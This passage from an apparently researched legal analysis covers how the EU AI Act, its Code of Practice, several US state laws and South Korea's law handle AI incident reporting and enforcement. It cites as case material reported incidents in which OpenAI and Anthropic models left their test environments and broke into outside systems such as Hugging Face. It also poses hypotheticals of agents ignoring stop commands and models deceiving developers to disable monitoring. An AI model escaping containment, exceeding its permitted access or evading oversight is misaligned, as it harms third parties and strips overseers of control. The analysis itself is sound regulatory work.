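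The AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in August, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal analysis, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). By 6 December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

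### Does the duty apply before a model's release?

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to providers of models already on the market. On this reading, OpenAI did not have to report the incident because its model was unreleased and in an internal test. The legal analysis in Huxiu reaches a similar conclusion because the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in development.

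The simplest reply is that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but the Code requires reporting even if a model's involvement led to the breach only indirectly. Testing a special version of Sol would not exempt OpenAI either, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

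In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For example, the argument based on Sol's release would not have applied if only the unreleased model had left the test environment and caused the same damage.

A case involving only an unreleased model would be harder to decide. Article 55(1)(c) does not expressly limit reporting to incidents with released models. It applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and OpenAI is one because of the models it sells. The duty to notify under Article 52 already applies before release, so the exclusion for development can't remove every duty before release. But Article 52 expressly refers to future models, unlike Article 55.

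The Code is clearer, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the preamble describes as including development before release. The commitment is therefore relevant when the Commission checks whether OpenAI and Anthropic follow the Code, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act excludes.

One could also argue that a model attacking a real company is no longer in a laboratory, and Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

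The argument for a duty to report is stronger in the Hugging Face case, because Sol was on the market. Küsters' reading is plausible for an incident that involves only unreleased models, and a provider that had not signed the Code could rely on it. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have also raised the research exemption in connection with the Commission's inquiries.

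### Was the harm serious enough?

Under the Code, the Hugging Face break-in counts as a cyberattack that compromised another company's systems, so the five-day deadline is the obvious one. The breach must also have been "serious", and it probably was, because it hit production infrastructure and required outside forensic help.

The incident fits the Act's own list less well. Nobody died, and Hugging Face recovered, so the disruption was not irreversible even if its platform counts as critical infrastructure. The cost of the investigation and repairs might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act sets no minimum sum. Theft of personal data could have indicated an infringement of fundamental rights, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the models stole no customer data.

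Whether the wiki incident qualifies as serious is more doubtful. Hennis (2026) finds in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the case does not obviously match any of the harms listed in the Act's definition. The Next Web adds that the Code sets no clear reporting deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways without measurable harm. The takeover of a website could count as a cybersecurity breach, but probably not a serious one if the site was dormant and nothing was stolen.

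If OpenAI did report the wiki, it may have gone further than the law required. Hennis says a company might do so because reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because a narrow reading of the definition would look bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. A company may also want its own staff to be the first to tell the AI Office about an incident.

### Do near misses count?

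The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The Act does not mention near misses, and the Code does not require a separate report for them. Signatories use information about near misses to identify risks, and include relevant data on them when reporting a serious incident. A near miss can also be a reason to review the company's Framework or update a Model Report.

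The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss indirectly. If a model leaves its test environment but staff stop it before it does any damage, the company may conclude that its safeguards are weaker than it thought. It would then have to update its Framework, and the AI Office would see the new version. But if the company decides no update is needed, the AI Office may never hear of the event.

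Near misses can warn of danger before anyone is harmed. Huxiu cites an investigation by security experts which found that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communication during tests in May but let training continue. A report at that point might have prompted the AI Office to ask questions two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters cites aviation as a precedent because its accident investigators examine test flights as well as normal operations.

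*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly to include events that "could have caused harm". It lists the policy goal as one of seven aspects to consider when designing a reporting system. If the main goal is to learn from mistakes, near misses are valuable because they are more common than actual harms. If the goal is to punish companies, a broad definition could discourage them from looking for problems.

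The main objection to reporting all near misses is that there would be too many. If one in a thousand of the test runs that Anthropic reviewed had counted as a near miss, the company would have had about 141 to report. Many would have been minor, such as an agent that tried to open a blocked website. The AI Office would have to sort through them all and could miss an important warning. A narrower duty that covers only cases where a model leaves its test environment would avoid most of this problem.

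### Wording that would settle the dispute

Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how to report incidents from tests before release, either in the Code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. None of the following wording is official, but it would settle the main points:

| Disputed point | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | The duty applies from the start of the large pre-training run, including during internal tests and internal use. |
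| Cyberattacks | Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is a serious incident, even if the model takes no data. |
| Near misses | Providers report every case in which a model leaves its test environment without permission, and summarise other near misses every three months. |
| Awareness | The deadline runs from the moment any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model was involved. |

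The wording on cyberattacks would cover the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, and probably the wiki case. Whether the RubyGems case is covered would depend on the rule for near misses, because the parties disagree about what the agents did there.

Guidance would be the quickest solution, but it is not binding, and the Court of Justice could reject it if it conflicts with Article 2(8). A change to the Code would apply only to signatories. To cover every provider with certainty, the EU would have to amend the Act, which takes much longer.

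Until one of these changes happens, a signatory can avoid most of the uncertainty by treating any unauthorised entry into an outside system as reportable within five days, whether or not the model is on the market.

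## How the European Commission checks and enforces compliance

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but they have to ask the Commission to act if the problem lies in the underlying model. The Commission's AI Office handles daily enforcement. It normally starts with informal talks and can then demand information, test the model and require changes. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate.

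### Informal contact

The AI Office calls its regular talks with providers "technical compliance dialogues". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes them as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Until August 2026, the Commission could not compel a provider to cooperate. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty and security, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

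### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it drew up under Articles 53 and 55, which for a signatory of the Code of Practice includes the Model Report, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

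A provider can be penalised for how it responds to the Commission even if its model complies with every other rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not answer the first, then fine the company if it still does not respond. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so a provider might not get one.

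### Evaluating the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on either of two grounds. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the upper tier, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that earlier answers were inadequate.

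The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can request:

- access through an API or from inside the company;
- the source code and the model's weights;
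- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model;
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, or more.

The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed, which matters because a slow connection can make a thorough test impossible. At one test run a minute, 10,000 runs would take about a week.

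The Commission can require the provider to disable logging that could track the testers, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Without logs, the provider can't see whether a test has gone wrong, so the Commission's testers would need to keep good records of their own. This is especially important for cyber tests, in which several models reached outside systems in 2026.

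### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can select them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

The Commission judges an expert's independence by considering any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider. It also looks at earlier appointments by the Commission and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and have adequate information security. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

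The regulation requires the Commission to take an expert's recent contract with a provider into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. For example, the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluators would probably have to explain their relationship with OpenAI before they could test any company's model for the Commission.

### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

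The requirement for a prior evaluation applies only to risk reduction. The overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, mentions no such condition for withdrawal. A provider that had to withdraw its main product without an evaluation would probably argue in court that the measure was disproportionate. Withdrawal also has little effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

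Under *Article 93*, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a company might promise to run all cyber tests on machines with no internet connection. If the company breaks that promise after the Commission has made it binding, the Commission can reopen the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by changing its behaviour, without being found to have broken the law.

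The Commission can order **interim measures** before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

This power is useful because a full case may take longer than a model stays at the frontier. But its legal basis is open to challenge. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings, and a provider could argue that a power to block a release goes well beyond that.

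### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for four kinds of conduct, whether intentional or negligent:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access for an evaluation.

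The first of these probably includes procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of an upper-tier model or appointing a representative in the EU, as the Future of Life Institute argues.

The maximum is the same for all four: 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. These invented companies show the effect:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
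|---|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75% |

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could bankrupt a small company. Article 101 has no lower cap for small providers, so they have to rely on the general requirement that a fine be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

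When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators typically charge for each day a company fails to comply. But it sets no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines. If a company would rather pay a fine than hand over its weights, the Commission may have to restrict the model's availability to put more pressure on the company.

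### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and require measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Before it decides, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond.

The provider has **at least 21 days** to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The period starts on the next working day after the provider receives the findings. If they arrived on Monday 1 March 2027, the earliest possible deadline would be 22 March. The provider can ask for an extension, giving reasons, before the deadline. The reply is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence.

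The provider gets **access to the Commission's file** once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents without redactions, but they may not share the contents with the provider. They have one week to ask for a version of a particular document that the provider may read. Neither the provider nor the outside experts can see the Commission's internal documents.

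These rules protect competitors whose information is in the file, but they might also limit the provider's own engineers, who may understand a test result best, to a redacted version of it.

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or within five years of its end if the conduct continued. The five years restart if the Commission requests information or access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings, up to a total of ten years. If a provider gave a misleading answer in October 2026 and the Commission sent a further request in October 2030, it could impose the fine until October 2035. Further steps could extend that to October 2036 at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

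### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they are less simple than the heading suggests. Mätzler's company, which represents non-EU providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then.

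The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies and publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the companies were developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. A developer that does not answer informal questions can therefore expect a formal request. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

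Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Virkkunen did not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

### What evidence the AI Office expects

The Commission has not published the questions, but Virkkunen has described their subjects. The last column of this table lists suggested records that would help a provider answer the questions.

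| Subject | What the Commission wants to know | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How the provider stops people or an AI from stealing the model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of | Access logs, network settings for each test environment, and results of attempts to break out |
| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what happens to their safety recommendations | Evaluators' contracts, the model versions they tested, and a dated response to each recommendation |
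| Monitoring after release | How the provider watches what people do with the model | Alerts, the time staff took to deal with them, and the changes that followed |
| Copyright | How the provider complies with EU copyright law | The copyright policy, the training-data summary, crawler settings and complaints from rights holders |

Most of these questions are about what a company does in practice. A company may promise in its Safety and Security Framework that staff will consider every outside recommendation, but only a record of the recommendations and the company's responses can show that they did.

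According to Mätzler, the AI Office also expected that by August providers would have checked whether their models were general-purpose and had systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It expected them to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply with all three of its chapters.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins before it gained its new powers, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, it sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's account of that report.

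According to Stanciuc, the requests were for more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 9 October, the European Commission also convened a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg's sources expected them in December or possibly January.

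The Act's exemption for research makes it uncertain whether the Commission could win such a case. Sources quoted by Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, which makes it hard to apply to a model not yet on the market.

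The Commission is in a stronger position to request information than to impose corrective measures. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell upper-tier models in the EU, and how they contain models in tests is some evidence of how they manage risk in general. Withdrawing a model from the market would have no effect if the model is unreleased. It would be more useful to restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem, as Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested to Soares. Pandit also proposed checking whether the two companies are keeping the commitments they made in the Code.

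A fine is unlikely to follow quickly. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's first duties for large platforms taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office runs separate channels for people who want to report a problem, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

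| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint | Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |

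A downstream company might complain that a provider will not tell it enough about a model's limits. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess it. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them.

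Downstream complaints are confidential but not anonymous. A company that depends on the provider for its main product may be afraid to complain, and its documents could later become part of the file that the provider has a right to see. The company should mark its business secrets clearly, because if the Commission has asked it to do so, the Commission may treat unmarked information as non-confidential. Employees are better protected because they can report anonymously through the Whistleblower Tool. They may also know more than any customer about unreleased models.

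None of the three channels is meant for a novelist who believes a developer trained a model on pirated copies of her books. She could try complaining under Article 85 to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. The Future of Life Institute considers this reading of the Act possible but unconfirmed.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026, expanded the AI Office's supervisory role. The office now also supervises many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, as well as AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

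One regulator can therefore examine a chatbot and the model behind it when the same company makes both. Before the change, a national authority might have investigated the chatbot while the AI Office investigated the model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, some high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also gives the AI Office new investigatory powers.

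### Can a small office check what providers tell it?

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to figures from Virkkunen reported by Pisonero Hernández. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph, who adds that there are even fewer independent experts qualified to test the most advanced models.

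Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a thorough check of one model takes five people three months. Forty people doing nothing else could then check 32 models a year. Epoch AI had found about that many models above the upper threshold by mid-2025, and the number is growing. The same people also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, answer complaints and prepare any case against OpenAI or Anthropic, whose lawyers can contest every step.

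The AI Office does not need to check everything, though. Suppose it verifies one in ten of a provider's statements, chosen at random, and always recognises a false one. A provider that makes 20 false statements would go undetected with a probability of

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Random checks therefore work well against a company that habitually misleads the regulator, and the prospect of a fine makes them more effective. They work much less well against a single false statement about the one test that matters, because they would miss that statement 90% of the time. To catch it, the AI Office needs direct access to the model, an employee willing to disclose the falsehood, or an outside evaluator who saw the same test.

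Critics who want the Commission to do more than request information have a good case. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls the first requests a necessary step but writes that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". Pandit warns that a provider can simply say it has fixed a problem or switched to another model. The Commission has not yet announced any evaluation under Article 92. One early evaluation of a leading model would show whether the AI Office can test a provider's claims itself.

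More staff would help only if the Commission is willing to use its powers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing as well as money and expertise. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Enforcing the Act could provoke a similar response, because most of the companies with the most advanced models are American.

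## Complying with state laws in the United States and with South Korea's law

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice already has a framework, test results and an incident procedure, and can reuse most of this work in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. In the American states it must also publish its framework and send regular filings to state agencies, and it needs to check each law's definition of an incident.

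The California Legislature acted first, passing *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act the same year but amended it before it took effect. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

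Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act repeats most of California's definitions almost word for word (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

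South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the act's safety duties for the most advanced AI a world first. The EU's duties had by then applied for more than five months.

| | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | EU |
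|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | 22 January 2026 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus other criteria | Over 10^25, or designation |
| Size test for the full duties | Revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | None | None |
| Framework | Published | Published | Published | Risk-management system; results go to the ministry | Sent to the AI Office under the Code |
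| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | No equivalent | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Reportable incident | Mainly injury from loss of control, or catastrophic harm | Same | Same | Developers must monitor and respond to safety incidents | Death and other serious harms; the Code adds cyber breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None in Article 32 | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
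| Independent check | Developer describes its use of third parties | Same | Annual audit | Ministry can investigate | External evaluators under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won, about $21,000 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who has the American duties

The American compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's upper threshold, but a developer's EU figure may not be the right one to compare with it. The three state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The EU total includes all three and comes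 to 1.1 × 10^26. On a literal reading of the state laws, the total is 8 × 10^25, which is below their threshold. A state could argue that generating the data was part of the training run, so the developer should get legal advice before relying on the lower figure.

A company above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

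In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations must therefore report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under these laws if it doesn't. The EU's fines, by contrast, have no exemption for small providers.

California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in SB 53 that those models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford a compliance team but a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Any change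 to the thresholds would still need a new law.

### What a developer adds to its EU work

The largest change from the Code is that a large developer in the United States must publish its framework on its website. The Code does not always require even a public summary. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

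The EU framework is a good first draft for this document. It already covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the state laws do not require its section on harmful manipulation. The developer needs to add anything the state laws require that the framework lacks, such as how the developer uses national and international standards, protects unreleased model weights, and decides that a modified model needs a new report.

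At release, the developer publishes a **transparency report** with the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A large developer also includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. In Illinois the summaries must also be machine-readable, so a PDF designed only for human readers may not be enough.

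Several other duties have no close equivalent in the EU:

- **Internal use:** every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California lets the developer choose the schedule, but New York's regulator has to agree to it.
- **Disclosure statement:** in New York and Illinois, a large developer must file its ownership and contact details before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It renews the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pays a share of the regulator's costs. A missing statement can cost $1,000 a day.
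- **Employee reports:** in California and Illinois, a large developer must give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, with monthly updates on the investigation. New York's amended law has no such rule.

The New York regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write further rules. It may consider requiring developers to send in their frameworks or share information after an incident. A compliance plan for New York should therefore allow for duties that are not yet in the statute.

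### Following one's own rules or showing that the risk is acceptable

The state laws mainly require a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then do what it said. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

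None of the three laws sets a limit on this risk. Suppose a framework allows the release of any model that succeeds in fewer than half of its tests for building a biological weapon. A developer that published and followed this limit would comply with that part of the law, however reckless the limit was. Under the Code, the same developer would have to justify the limit to the AI Office and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission could disagree and require the developer to reduce the risk.

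The difference is smaller in practice than on paper, because the EU also lets developers choose their own limits. But under the American approach, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A promise to test every model for 20 days before release, for example, is easier to enforce than a promise to test models "appropriately". New York tries to counter this by requiring the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not contain.

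Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53's focus on transparency as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, scoring the law against ten governance principles, including safety and accountability, and finding only partial or vague alignment. Brookings' defence is sound as long as the law produces useful evidence, which depends on how detailed the frameworks are and how many incidents developers have to report.

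### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's Act has separate rules for "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI. High-performance AI is defined by training compute and is subject to the safety duties in Article 32. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, which is defined by its use, such as in healthcare. A system can be both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out. The high-performance threshold is for cumulative training compute, as Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) states. Stimson mistakenly gives it as 10^26 operations *per second*, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

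Exceeding the compute threshold of 10^26 may not be enough to bring a system under Article 32. The draft decree also required the system to meet criteria that the science ministry would set in a notice (Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the ministry's draft safety notice combined the compute threshold with risk-based criteria.

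A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the ministry, as FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* explains. An EU Framework and Model Report should contain most of what the developer needs. Some foreign companies without an office in South Korea must also appoint a representative there.

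The details were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. On 24 August, the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, commented on a draft notice about how to carry out the Article 32 duties and asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the Act. The duties themselves have applied since January, so a developer would take a risk by waiting for the final notice before starting.

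The financial risk is small, though. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim writes that the ministry can investigate whether developers meet the safety requirements, but fines under the Act cannot exceed 30 million won. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* converts this to about $21,000, which equals three weeks of New York's daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement.

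### One incident under every law

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that runs warehouses in New York and Rotterdam. The agent ignores a command to stop, and its forklifts seriously injure two workers in each city. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer receives logs that show what happened. Other customers still use the same agent.

| Time since the logs arrived | Deadline | What the developer must do |
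|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 9:00 | Warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, because other workers are in imminent danger (all three states) |
| 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | Report to New York's regulator, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and to the AI Office for serious harm to health |

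If one of the Rotterdam workers dies on 8 March, the EU deadline moves up to 11 March, ten days after the developer learned of its model's involvement. The American deadlines stay the same, and the developer may amend the reports it has already filed. If South Korea's law covers the model, the developer must respond to the incident through its risk-management system, but Article 32 doesn't specify a number of days for reporting it.

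The reporting periods also begin at different moments. In New York and Illinois, the period begins once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In California, it begins on "discovering" the incident. If staff took until 8 March to confirm that the agent had ignored the command, the developer could argue that its California deadline was 23 March, but a New York report filed on 8 March would be four days late. The safest procedure is to treat the first credible evidence as the start of every period and send the same basic facts to all the authorities by the earliest deadline.

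This incident is reportable in the three states because a loss of control caused bodily injury. Their laws recognise three other kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

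The EU's list is based on the harm itself, so many events are reportable on only one side of the Atlantic.

| Event | The three American states | EU, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model ignores a stop command and a worker breaks a finger | Yes, because any bodily injury is enough | Probably not, because the harm to health is not serious |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
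| Criminals use a model to hack a company and cause $20 million in damage | No | Yes, within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | No, unless the developer or user had lost control of the model | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model deceives its developer and disables monitoring during internal use, but causes no harm | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not, though it may count as a near miss |

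The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably not reportable under SB 53. The reported effects were far below the law's thresholds for catastrophic harm and included no injuries. The incident would have been reportable only if the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and this had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Leaving a test environment to look for answers does not obviously meet that description.

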